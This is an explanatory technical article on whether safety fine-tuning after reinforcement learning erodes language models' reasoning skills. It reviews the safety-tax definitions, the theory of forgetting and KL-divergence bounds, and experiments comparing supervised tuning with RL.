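# Does safety fine-tuning erode reasoning skills learned through reinforcement learning?

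## The training stages and how a loss is measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Many learn to do this through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Developers commonly add safety tuning afterwards, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or handle them with care. Researchers have not yet settled whether safety tuning damages the model's reasoning, by how much, or under what conditions.

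Researchers disagree about the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines the loss of general performance as something that tuning on safety data will "inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, treats the loss as something that appears under particular training and evaluation protocols, and recommends measuring it instead of assuming it. Experimental results also differ. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), tuning several reasoning models on SafeChain, a public dataset of safety examples with long reasoning, lowered accuracy by roughly 20%, even with ordinary reasoning problems mixed in. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that tuning on only 1,000 examples produced strong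 safety that also generalized well across reasoning tasks. SafeChain's makers had reported that it could raise some reasoning scores, but *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) contradicted this with a sample of the same data.

Results this far apart partly reflect which model someone tuned, on what text, and what they compared it with afterwards.

### From pretraining to safety tuning

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The base model for DeepSeek-R1, a well-known open reasoning model, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). A pretrained model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

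Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies that disposition. The developer collects prompts with good responses, written by people or by another model, and training raises the probability of each response, token by token. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such text off-policy because the model being trained did not produce it. On-policy data is text that the current model has just generated.

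RL with verifiable rewards is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own attempts. It tries a problem without seeing a worked solution, and a simple program checks the result by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running code against tests. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples sixteen answers to each question and scores each one relative to the others. Suppose four of the sixteen are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so every correct answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and every wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. If all sixteen answers are right, or all wrong,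 every reward equals the average and the question contributes nothing.

Reinforcement learning (RL) can greatly improve a model's reasoning without any examples to imitate. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model trained without supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raised its score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9% over the course of its RL training.

In the simplest account of training, safety tuning comes last. The usual reason is that reasoning training often weakens the safe behaviour a model learned earlier, as Kini, Reddy and colleagues found in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026). Real pipelines are more complicated. For example, DeepSeek-R1's training alternated between SFT and RL, and its final RL stage rewarded both safety and correct reasoning.

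Most published experiments use SFT for safety tuning, with training examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. The refusals take two quite different forms. In the one-line form, an invented request for a way to open a neighbour's letterbox without leaving a mark would have the chain of thought "This is not allowed," and the answer "Sorry, I can't help with that."

The reasoned form has the same outcome but a much longer chain of thought, such as: "The letterbox belongs to someone else, and the wish to leave no mark suggests the neighbour isn't supposed to know. Maybe a letter went to the wrong address. But then the neighbour or the post office could hand it over, and instructions for forcing the lock would mostly help someone steal mail. I'll decline and mention the other route." The model then declines in its answer and suggests asking the neighbour.

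Both examples teach the model to refuse. The one-line version also teaches it to end its chain of thought after four words, even though the model's reasoning skill depends on thinking at length.

A developer can also use RL for safety tuning. The model writes its own response to a harmful request, and a second model scores how safe the response is, since no simple program can check that. DeepSeek-AI trained such a scoring model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

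### RL-trained and distilled models

Large-scale RL is expensive. A cheaper way to get a reasoning model is to train a smaller model, by ordinary SFT, to reproduce chains of thought written by a strong reasoning model. The result is called a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek made a family of these from existing Qwen and Llama models. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek trained the Qwen versions, which have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples it had curated with R1, and ran no RL on the small models themselves.

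On AIME 2024, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6%, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly with RL scored 47.0%, according to figures that *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) takes from DeepSeek's report. Besides scoring well, distilled models are free to download and small enough for a university laboratory to retrain, which helps explain why safety researchers use them. Their names can be misleading, however. *Finding and Reactivating*, for instance, calls its models "R1-7B" and "R1-14B", although they are distilled models that did not go through the RL that made R1 a good reasoner. The three models in the main experiments of Huang and colleagues had also learned their long reasoning by SFT.

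This is a serious gap for the question of whether safety tuning erodes skills from RL. A distilled model learned to reason through SFT on outside text, and safety tuning is more SFT on different text. An RL-trained model, meaning one whose own weights RL has updated on reasoning tasks, developed the skill from its own successes and failures, so SFT on refusals from an outside source is a change in the kind of training. That difference could plausibly make the skill either harder or easier to erode. RL may leave the skill closer to what the base model could already do, and so harder to dislodge, or outside text may pull the model away from the outputs that RL had refined. A result on distilled models cannot decide between these possibilities, so it is evidence about safety tuning in general but not direct evidence about skills that came from RL.

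### The tax as a number

A loss of ability from safety training is usually called a tax, a term that predates reasoning models. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant whatever one gives up by insisting on an AI that robustly tries to do what one wants. Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), described it as "extra technical cost for safety", which would include engineering effort as well as any loss of ability.

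*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured the alignment tax, out of concern that "aligned models may be weaker than raw or unaligned models". The researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before each test question and compared scores with and without them. On two programming tests, the small models did worse with the conversations, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, scores fell slightly at every model size. This intervention was mild because it was mostly prompting, and the conversations contained no refusals of harmful requests. Askell and colleagues cautioned that heavier interventions might reduce performance more. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and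 colleagues (2022) used "alignment tax" for performance losses caused by training, and worried that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax.

"Safety tax" is the narrower term that Huang and colleagues coined for the part that safety tuning takes from reasoning. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give it an exact form. The reasoning score of a model is its expected reward on harmless reasoning problems, averaged over the problems and over the answers the model might give to each. Then

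safety tax = max(0, score before safety tuning − score after)

If a model solves 80% of problems before tuning and 74% afterwards, the tax is max(0, 80 − 74) = 6 percentage points. If it solves 83% afterwards, the difference is −3 and the tax is zero. A drop of 6 percentage points from 80% is also a relative drop of 7.5%, and papers don't always make clear which measure they are reporting.

To measure erosion, the final model has to be compared with the reasoning model as it stood just before safety tuning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead defines the alignment tax as the pretrained model's score minus the final model's score. If a model scores 40% after pretraining, 80% after reasoning training and 60% after safety tuning, it has gained 20 points by this definition, even though it lost 20 points during safety tuning.

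The definition also doesn't distinguish between the reasons an answer earned no reward. A wrong derivation, a chain of thought that stops too soon, and a refusal to solve a harmless algebra problem all lower the score by the same amount.

Nobody can observe the expected score itself. Experimenters estimate it from benchmarks, and four of these come up again and again:

- AIME (the American Invitational Mathematics Examination) is a hard competition for school students in which every answer is a whole number; the 2024 edition has 30 problems.
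- MATH-500 consists of 500 competition problems from a larger collection called MATH, most of them easier than AIME.
- GPQA is a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level biology, physics and chemistry; its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions.
- LiveCodeBench takes programming problems from contest sites and runs the model's code against tests. It started with 400 problems in 2024 and keeps growing, so a score refers to a range of dates (August 2024 to January 2025 in DeepSeek's report).

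The fewer problems a benchmark has, the more each one affects the score. One problem is worth 0.2 points on MATH-500, 0.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 3.3 points on AIME, so a ten-point fall on AIME can be three problems. Careful evaluators have the model answer each problem many times and report the average share of correct answers, called pass@1. This reduces the effect of chance in a single attempt, but the AIME score still depends on only thirty problems.

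The floor at zero also biases the measured tax upward. Scores vary randomly between measurements, and the formula counts random drops but treats random gains as zero, so a round of tuning that changed nothing would still show a positive tax about half the time. Averaging the tax across benchmarks makes the bias worse. If a model gains three points on one benchmark and loses three on another, its average tax is 1.5 points when the formula is applied to each benchmark separately, but zero when it is applied to the combined score. For small effects, the signed difference in scores is more informative.

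### Forgetting, replay and regularization

When a model gets worse at an earlier skill after training on a later task, researchers call it forgetting, which they studied in neural networks long before language models. It happens because all of a model's skills share one set of weights. If the training data consists only of refusals, the objective has no term for algebra, so nothing in it penalizes an update that makes the model better at refusing but worse at algebra.

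The word "forgetting" suggests that a capability has been erased, which may not have happened. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes forgetting, which destroys a capability in the weights, from an alignment tax, which only suppresses it. A benchmark score cannot distinguish between the two, and most experimental papers use "forgetting" to mean only the fall in performance.

Replay is one of two standard ways to limit the loss of an earlier skill. It mixes examples of the earlier task into the later training, such as a thousand mathematics problems alongside a thousand refusals, so that the objective again rewards algebra. For a skill learned through SFT, the earlier examples are the old training texts. For a skill learned through RL, there may be only problems and a checking program, so the developer must either save some of the model's own correct solutions to train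 on or run the RL problems again alongside the safety examples. Sun and colleagues run the RL problems again, combining safety prompts, reasoning problems and harmless requests in the same update.

Regularization leaves the training data unchanged and adds a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its earlier version. One form measures the change in the weights. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) pull every weight back at each step by a small fraction of its distance from its starting value. Another form measures the change in outputs using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every next token and rises as those probabilities diverge. If the old model opened an answer with "Let" 90% of the time and "I" 10% of the time, and the new model uses each 50%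 of the time, the divergence of the new from the old at that token is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

A strong enough penalty of either kind will preserve the reasoning but also keep the model from learning to refuse. The effect of the KL penalty also depends a good deal on which prompts the developer uses to compute it. If these are all harmful requests, the penalty does not directly limit how the model's answers to mathematics problems change. Even a penalty averaged over many kinds of prompt can stay low despite harmful changes on rare ones, as Kini and colleagues note in discussing earlier work.

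## What theory predicts when supervised tuning follows reinforcement learning

SFT changes a model's weights in many small steps, and the simplest theory of the safety tax concerns just one of them.

### A single update

A training loss measures how badly a model does on some data. Its gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Each update moves the weights a short way against the gradient, and the learning rate sets how far. Safety tuning moves against the gradient of the safety loss, whatever that does to the reasoning loss. Sun and colleagues work out the side effect on reasoning. If one ignores terms containing the square of the learning rate, it is

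change in reasoning performance = learning rate × (safety gradient · reasoning gradient)

Performance here is the negative of the reasoning loss. The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A negative inner product means the safety update harms reasoning.

If a model has only two weights and its reasoning gradient is (1, 0), only the first weight affects reasoning. With a safety gradient of (−0.6, 0.8) and a learning rate of 0.01, the safety update adds 0.006 to the first weight and subtracts 0.008 from the second. The change to the first weight raises the reasoning loss by 0.006. The formula gives the matching change in performance, 0.01 × −0.6 = −0.006, which is a drop of 0.6 percentage points if performance is the share of problems solved. If the safety gradient were (0.6, 0.8), the update would improve reasoning by the same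 amount.

So the first-order argument doesn't by itself predict a loss of reasoning skill. To first order, the outcome depends on the angle between two gradients, which has to be measured. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses the same expansion but notes that the tax can also come from data curation, badly specified objectives, miscalibrated refusals, optimizer settings and the sensitivity of benchmarks. The paper also replaces the benchmark score with a loss on reference text, because a score usually has no gradient. That loss can rise somewhat without any answer going from right to wrong.

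Both gradients in the example have length 1, so −0.6 is also the cosine of the angle between them. Cosines in real models tend to be much smaller. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared training gradients with the direction from a safety-aligned model's weights back to its pretrained weights, and found cosines of about 0.006 over the whole model. The comparison didn't include a reasoning gradient, but with billions of weights, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular, even when they are related. In one layer, restricting the comparison to the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most raised the cosine from 0.029 to 0.119. Even a tiny cosine can accompany real damage, because the inner product also depends on the gradients' lengths. Two gradients of length 10 with a cosine of −0.006 have an inner product of −0.6, the same as in the example.

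An average over the whole network may also hide conflicts in parts of it. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) therefore computes a separate cosine for each attention head, between a gradient from harmful prompts only and one from general benchmark questions. An attention head is a small component that carries information between positions in the text. The conflict score runs from 0, when the two gradients point in the same direction, to 1, when they point in opposite directions, and a cosine of −0.6 would score 0.8.

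In the activations of two models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compared the direction that separates refusing from complying with the direction that separates correct from incorrect reasoning. The two were weakly opposed in the middle and later layers, with a mean absolute cosine of about 0.13. The paper studied reasoning training that weakens safety, but the opposition is symmetric, so pushing activations towards refusal should also push them slightly away from correct reasoning. However, a weight update need not move activations along either direction.

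If RL has run until no small change of the weights improves the reward, the reasoning gradient is zero, and the first-order formula predicts that no safety update will change reasoning performance. The damage then comes from the terms that the formula leaves out, which depend on how sharply performance curves away from its peak. Sun and colleagues bound the damage for training that combines safety and reasoning data and removes the part of each safety gradient that conflicts with reasoning (gradient projection). The total drop in reasoning performance is at most L/2 times the sum of the squared step lengths, where L is an upper limit on how fast the reasoning gradient changes as the weights change. With L = 10 and steps of length 0.01, each step can lower performance by up to 0.0005 and a thousand steps by up to 0.5, so the bound guarantees very little. If the steps are a tenth as long, the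 limit per step is a hundred times smaller, and the total limit falls to 0.05 even with ten times as many steps.

### How far the reward can move

Adding up thousands of updates this way requires the gradients at every one of them. A different approach ignores the route and compares only the model before tuning with the model after it. Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, do this for SFT that follows RL. Let B be the KL divergence of the tuned model from the RL model, averaged over the task's prompts, and let Rmax be the largest size a reward can have. Then

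change in average reward ≤ Rmax × √(2B)

Niu and colleagues present this as a limit on how much SFT can increase the reward. But their proof bounds the absolute difference, so the same limit applies to how much SFT can decrease it.

The proof uses the total variation distance between the two models, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of answers. The average reward can't change by more than 2 × Rmax × this distance, because it changes only as probability moves between answers. Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to √(KL/2). Combining these two limits gives the bound for one prompt, and averaging over prompts preserves it.

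Suppose each correct answer earns +1, each wrong one earns −1, and B is 0.02. The average reward can then change by at most √0.04 = 0.2. Going from always wrong to always right would change it by 2, so 0.2 corresponds to 10 percentage points of accuracy. This bound is close to the best possible, because on a question with two possible answers, a model that falls from 50% to 40% correct has moved by a KL divergence of about 0.0201, just above B.

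A small divergence therefore rules out a large loss of accuracy, but accuracy can stay the same even when the divergence is large. The two models in the earlier example differed only in how often they opened an answer with "Let" or "I". Their divergence was 0.51, so the bound allows their accuracy to differ by about 50 points. If both openings lead to the right solution equally often, the two models are equally accurate.

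Reasoning models get less out of the bound than other models do, because their answers are long. B covers the whole response, and small divergences at each token add up. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make the length explicit in a bound they derived for models that handle images and text:

change in average reward ≤ reward range × √(H × D / 2)

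H is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token, measured along text written by the old model. If D is 0.0002 and each answer scores 0 or 1, a limit of 100 tokens keeps the change in average score within 10 percentage points. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the bound is 100 points, which is no restriction. Bringing it back to 10 points would require an average divergence of 0.000002 per token. A small per-token divergence is therefore weak reassurance for a model that reasons at length, although long reasoning is not necessarily fragile, since a model can correct mistakes as it reasons.

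The bound also needs the divergence on the old task's prompts, but RL algorithms such as GRPO compute their KL penalty on prompts from the task in training. Luo and colleagues point out that divergence on the new prompts can substitute for divergence on the old ones only when the two kinds of prompt are similar. *TMS* (2026) proves a similar bound for any held-out task with scores between 0 and 1, but its constant is twice as large as necessary. With a divergence of 0.02 on every prompt, its bound is 20 points instead of 10.

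Luo and colleagues also connect the divergence to the weights. The divergence is at its lowest when the weights haven't changed, so for small changes it grows with the square of the weight change:

KL ≈ ½ × (weight change)ᵀ × F × (weight change)

The Fisher information matrix F measures how sensitive the old model's outputs on the old task are to each weight and to combinations of weights. Halving every weight change cuts the divergence to a quarter but only halves the possible loss of reward, which scales with the square root of the divergence. Weights that barely affect the old task can move a long way with almost no loss of reward, so the total distance a model has moved in weight space is a poor guide to how much reasoning it may have lost. Later sections cover experiments that test whether measured divergence tracks forgetting.

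### Must SFT after RL lower the reward?

The bounds limit how much reward SFT could take away. Niu and colleagues argue that SFT after RL must take some away. In their Theorem 4.1, SFT moves the model by an average KL divergence between *a* and *A*, both positive and finite. The reward then falls by at least *a* × λ, where λ is a positive number giving the reward lost per unit of divergence. From this and a companion theorem on the reverse order of training, they conclude that developers should treat SFT and RL as a single optimization problem.

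The argument depends almost entirely on λ. The proof assumes that the RL model is at a peak of the reward and infers that every nearby model gets less reward, by at least λ for each unit of divergence. This doesn't follow, because a model's outputs can change without changing its reward. For example, a question might have two equally correct answers, "4" and "four". The RL model gives the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and SFT reverses these probabilities. The divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76, which is large, but the reward stays the same because both models are always right. Mathematics problems usually have many correct derivations, so such harmless changes are normal for a reasoning model.

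The paper's own formula for the outcome of RL is also hard to reconcile with the idea that RL ends at a peak in reward. In that formula, RL maximizes the reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. At the optimum, each answer's probability is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the starting model is right half the time, rewards are +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and β is 1, RL ends at 88% correct. SFT on correct answers could then raise the accuracy to 95%, which would also raise the average reward.

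The argument still fails if we set β aside and let RL reach 100%. A model that is always right gives every wrong answer a probability of zero. If a tuned model sometimes errs, its KL divergence from that model is infinite, because the formula divides by that zero, and the theorem excludes infinite divergences. The theorem then covers only tuned models that never err, and these lose no performance. One could limit the claim to models that a given network can represent, among which RL might well settle on a peak below 100%. But whether performance falls in every direction from such a peak depends on the particular network, and Niu and colleagues offer no argument that it does.

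Safety tuning violates a more basic assumption made by Niu and colleagues, that the SFT and RL prompts come from the same distribution. The RL prompts are problems in mathematics and code, while the safety tuning prompts are harmful requests. The theorem applies to reasoning only if the divergence on the mathematics prompts is at least *a*, and the safety examples contain no targets for those prompts. If refusal training left the model's mathematics untouched, that divergence would be zero and the theorem wouldn't apply. The theorem therefore can't be used to determine whether refusal training affects mathematics, because applying it requires assuming an effect.

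Niu and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. They first used RL to train it to label sentences from CoLA, a collection of 10,657 English sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. The reward was +1 for a right label and −1 for a wrong one, and training continued until it converged. They then ran SFT for two passes over correctly labeled examples of the same task. The model scored about 69.5% before RL and about 67.2% after RL and SFT.

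The score after RL and before SFT is the most important one for judging erosion. Niu and colleagues plot it without stating its value, and describe a sharp drop in reward once SFT begins. The drop is evidence that SFT can undo gains from RL even when the task, prompts and correct answers stay the same. The comparison with the base model is weaker evidence. The gap is just over two points, based on one sampled answer per sentence, and with a test set of 1,000 sentences, chance alone would give each score a standard error of about 1.5 points. Oddly, SFT on correct labels also left the model worse at the labelled task than the base model, which may point to a problem with the SFT itself. One possible problem is format, since the tuned model wrote its labels in slightly different forms and Niu and colleagues had to loosen the scoring to avoid counting these as errors.

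The experiment tested grammatical judgement, a one-word classification task, and included no refusals or long chains of thought. It supports the claim that later SFT can make a model lose a skill sharpened by RL, but only for one very small model. It can't show how much mathematical ability a large reasoning model would lose after fine-tuning on a thousand refusals.

### Why SFT might overwrite more than other methods

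Several experimenters had already reported that SFT on a new task tends to damage old skills more than training on the model's own outputs does. Two theory papers from October 2026 propose quite different mechanisms for this.

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) models reasoning as a walk on a graph. Each node is a state of the argument, such as an equation, and each edge is a step from one state to another. States that differ only by routine manipulation form a cluster. Steps within a cluster are easy, and steps between clusters are the ideas that solve the problem. A task gives the model a starting node and a cluster to reach.

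The analysis compares SFT with on-policy self-distillation. In self-distillation, the model attempts a problem without a hint and learns to match the probabilities that the same model assigns to each step when its prompt includes a hint. In the theory, the hint names only the steps between clusters on a correct path, so self-distillation changes the model's behaviour only at the nodes where those steps begin. SFT trains on the complete path and changes the probabilities at every node along it, including the routine nodes that other tasks share.

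From this they prove that self-distillation on later tasks never lowers the probability of an important step learned earlier. Under SFT, the probability of old solution paths that conflict with the new task falls towards zero as training continues, while the other paths can survive. Suppose a model solves an old problem 90% of the time by ten correct paths, each with a probability of 9%, and six of them conflict with the new task. The success rate then falls towards 36%, the combined probability of the other four.

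The theorem on SFT holds however the old probability is spread over the paths, so it covers a skill learned through RL. But the spread strongly affects how much of the skill a conflict would destroy. Uemura and Suzuki cite earlier theory in which RL concentrates a model on paths that were already likely. If one path carried 85 of those 90 points, a conflict with that path would destroy almost the whole skill, while a conflict with all the others would remove only five points. Under that theory, RL could leave a skill either more fragile or more robust than SFT would, depending on which paths are in conflict.

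These results need strong assumptions. They assume that tasks with overlapping inputs compete only over routine steps and never over the important ones, which Uemura and Suzuki themselves call a strong condition. The pretrained model must already handle the routine steps well and give every important step some small probability. Self-distillation is gentler than SFT, but it leaves the pretrained model's routine errors in place, while SFT can correct them. The SFT theorem also requires the inputs of the two tasks to overlap. When they are perpendicular, training on one has no effect on the other, just as perpendicular gradients had none in the single update. The theory has to take as given how far a harmful request and a geometry problem overlap inside a real model.

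Uemura and Suzuki ran two tests. The first used an artificial graph with 13 clusters and four tasks, built to satisfy the assumptions. SFT lost much of its performance on the first three tasks and self-distillation kept it, which confirms the mathematics but is little evidence about language models. The second test trained Qwen3-1.7B on algebra problems and then on probability problems, with four random seeds. Both methods improved performance on probability, but only self-distillation preserved performance on algebra. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the self-distillation runs used a slowly changing teacher for stability and capped the divergence between hinted and unhinted outputs at 0.1, which by itself limits how far the model can move. Each run used one method for both subjects, so none tested SFT after RL.

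*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT with RL in a much simpler setting. The model gives one-token answers to yes-or-no questions, and each of the two meanings has several equally correct wordings. The SFT teacher is always right but favours some wordings over others, while the RL reward depends only on the meaning. Liang and colleagues split the model's weights into a part for meaning and a part for style, and show that on the same prompt SFT and RL move the part for meaning in the same direction. Their effects on style differ, because a model that starts with no preference among wordings never acquires one from RL but learns the teacher's preference from SFT.

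A preference about wording can turn into a wrong answer because the model outputs its highest-scoring token. Suppose that on an old question every wording of "yes", the correct answer, scores 2.0 and every wording of "no" scores 1.0. The model then goes through SFT on a new task, with a teacher who nearly always phrases "no" the same way but varies the phrasing of "yes". On the old question, this might add 1.8 to the teacher's usual "no" and 0.5 to the best "yes". The scores are now 2.8 and 2.5, so the model answers "no", although every training example was correct. Refusals in safety data are often worded very uniformly, as in the one-line form described earlier, so this mechanism is at least plausible for safety tuning.

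The formal result is narrower because it assumes that both methods start from a model that is perfect on the old task and has no preference among wordings. No pretrained language model meets this condition. The result also requires that the new task's prompts be off-centre in a particular sense, that the teacher's preference be stronger for one meaning than for the other, and that each update average over all possible prompts. Under these conditions, SFT causes errors on both the old task and the new one, and RL causes none. In simulations with only 25 prompts per task, RL also caused errors, though fewer than SFT at every learning rate. With averaging over all prompts, the gap between SFT and RL disappeared when Liang and colleagues removed either the off-centre prompts or the teacher's preferences.

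The two theories make different predictions about longer training. In Uemura and Suzuki's model, more SFT on the new task keeps eroding the conflicting paths. In Liang and colleagues' model, continued SFT with small enough steps and full averaging brings the errors back to zero on both tasks. This happens because all their tasks share one rule for what counts as correct, so practice on the new task eventually strengthens the old one. Safety tuning shares no such rule with mathematics, because learning which requests to refuse gives no practice at solving equations. In that respect it looks more like Uemura and Suzuki's graph model, where later training doesn't repair the paths it has overwritten.

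## Experiments on forgetting outside safety tuning

Theory does not establish how large the loss is. Several groups have measured it by further training an already trained model on something other than safety, such as chemistry questions or arithmetic puzzles.

### The order of the stages

In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of SFT on top of reasoning learned through RL. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics, with SFT, with RL, and with both in either order. The SFT examples were solutions written by other models. They tested the resulting models on AIME 2024, MATH-500, AMC (a competition easier than AIME), Minerva (university-level quantitative problems) and a set of olympiad problems.

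| Training | Average | MATH-500 | AMC | Olympiad | Minerva | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.0 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 29.6 | 16.5 | 14.1 |
| SFT | 47.3 | 83.0 | 53.2 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 21.2 |
| RL | 49.4 | 83.6 | 59.3 | 46.6 | 36.4 | 21.2 |
| SFT, then RL | 52.5 | 86.4 | 59.3 | 53.1 | 39.3 | 24.5 |
| RL, then SFT | 37.4 | 73.6 | 40.4 | 30.7 | 32.0 | 10.5 |
| RL, then SFT with a KL penalty | 38.3 | 70.2 | 45.2 | 36.3 | 26.5 | 13.1 |

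RL raised the average by 15.4 points, and SFT afterwards removed 12.0 of them. Poor SFT examples can't fully explain the drop, because the starting model reached 47.3 through SFT alone, about ten points higher than the model trained with RL and then SFT.

Fu and colleagues explain the asymmetry through entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability across possible next tokens. An even split between two tokens gives an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives about 0.06. RL had made the model nearly deterministic. When SFT began on this model, entropy jumped and accuracy fell sharply. Entropy then declined slowly and levelled off after about 90 training steps. During SFT on the starting model, entropy rose only briefly, then kept falling while accuracy improved. They conclude that RL reduces a model's plasticity, or capacity to learn from further training.

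The jump would be expected from the SFT loss. SFT pushes up the score of each demonstrated token in proportion to one minus the probability the model already gives it, so a token at 1% gets a push of 0.99 and a token at 50% gets 0.5. A nearly deterministic model is therefore pushed hardest where the outside solution uses tokens the model rarely produces. It is less clear whether low entropy caused the drop in accuracy. Entropy and accuracy moved together, but they would also do so if the unfamiliar text disturbed both.

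The KL penalty recovered less than one point on average, and scores on MATH-500 and Minerva were lower with it than without it. Fu and colleagues suggest that SFT and RL are fundamentally incompatible when SFT comes second. That goes too far, since the result shows only that one strength of penalty failed, and a strong enough penalty would have left the model at 49.4.

The baselines in this literature may also be unreliable. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work that traced some of other methods' reported gains over SFT-then-RL to bugs in the training framework. Once the bugs were fixed, plain SFT-then-RL gave the best results. If a similar bug had weakened the SFT runs in SRFT, the true loss would be smaller than 12 points.

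This test was harsh in one respect. The SFT examples covered the same subject as the RL training but showed the model a different way to write its solutions, so they conflicted with that training more directly than refusals would.

### SFT or RL as the second stage

Niu and colleagues' grammar experiment also put SFT after RL, but most other experiments start from a general instruction-following model and compare SFT with RL as the next stage. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. For SFT on mathematics, they had DeepSeek-R1 generate up to sixteen solutions to each problem and kept one correct solution. For RL, they used the same problems and rewarded correct answers, with no KL penalty. They measured forgetting as the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks of common sense, factual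 knowledge, instruction following and programming.

A model forgets less if it is trained less, whatever the method, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping old skills. Under RL, scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly flat as the model improved on the new task. Under SFT they fell, most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss. SFT on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off in Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

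*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; and Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target number. SFT trained the models on correct answers from a much larger Llama model. In the results for the two largest models, "loss" is the average drop in percentage points on tasks outside the training, so a negative loss is an improvement.

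| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

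Two of the tests behind the average measure safe behaviour, so the losses aren't purely losses of ability. The losses also vary widely: after SFT on IFEval, the Qwen model lost 5.6 points and the Llama model lost 27.8. The examples came from a Llama model, so a mismatch between teacher and student could explain this gap only if it hurt the Llama student more, whereas one would expect it to hurt the Qwen student more.

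*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that forgetting after SFT depends on the match between teacher and student. Its SFT examples came from Qwen3-32B. A Gemma model trained on them forgot far more broadly than a Qwen model did, and the Qwen model beat the RL-trained models on GPQA Diamond, which was outside its training. So SFT doesn't always cause more forgetting than RL, and results from one teacher-student pair may not hold for another.

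### Why RL forgets less

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL forgets less because it stays closer to the starting model. They say forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the starting model and the tuned model, measured on prompts from the new task. They developed the idea on an image network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it to recognize clothing and to label handwritten digits, counting any label with the same parity as the digit as correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve relating forgetting to divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. For the language models, the figure was 71%.

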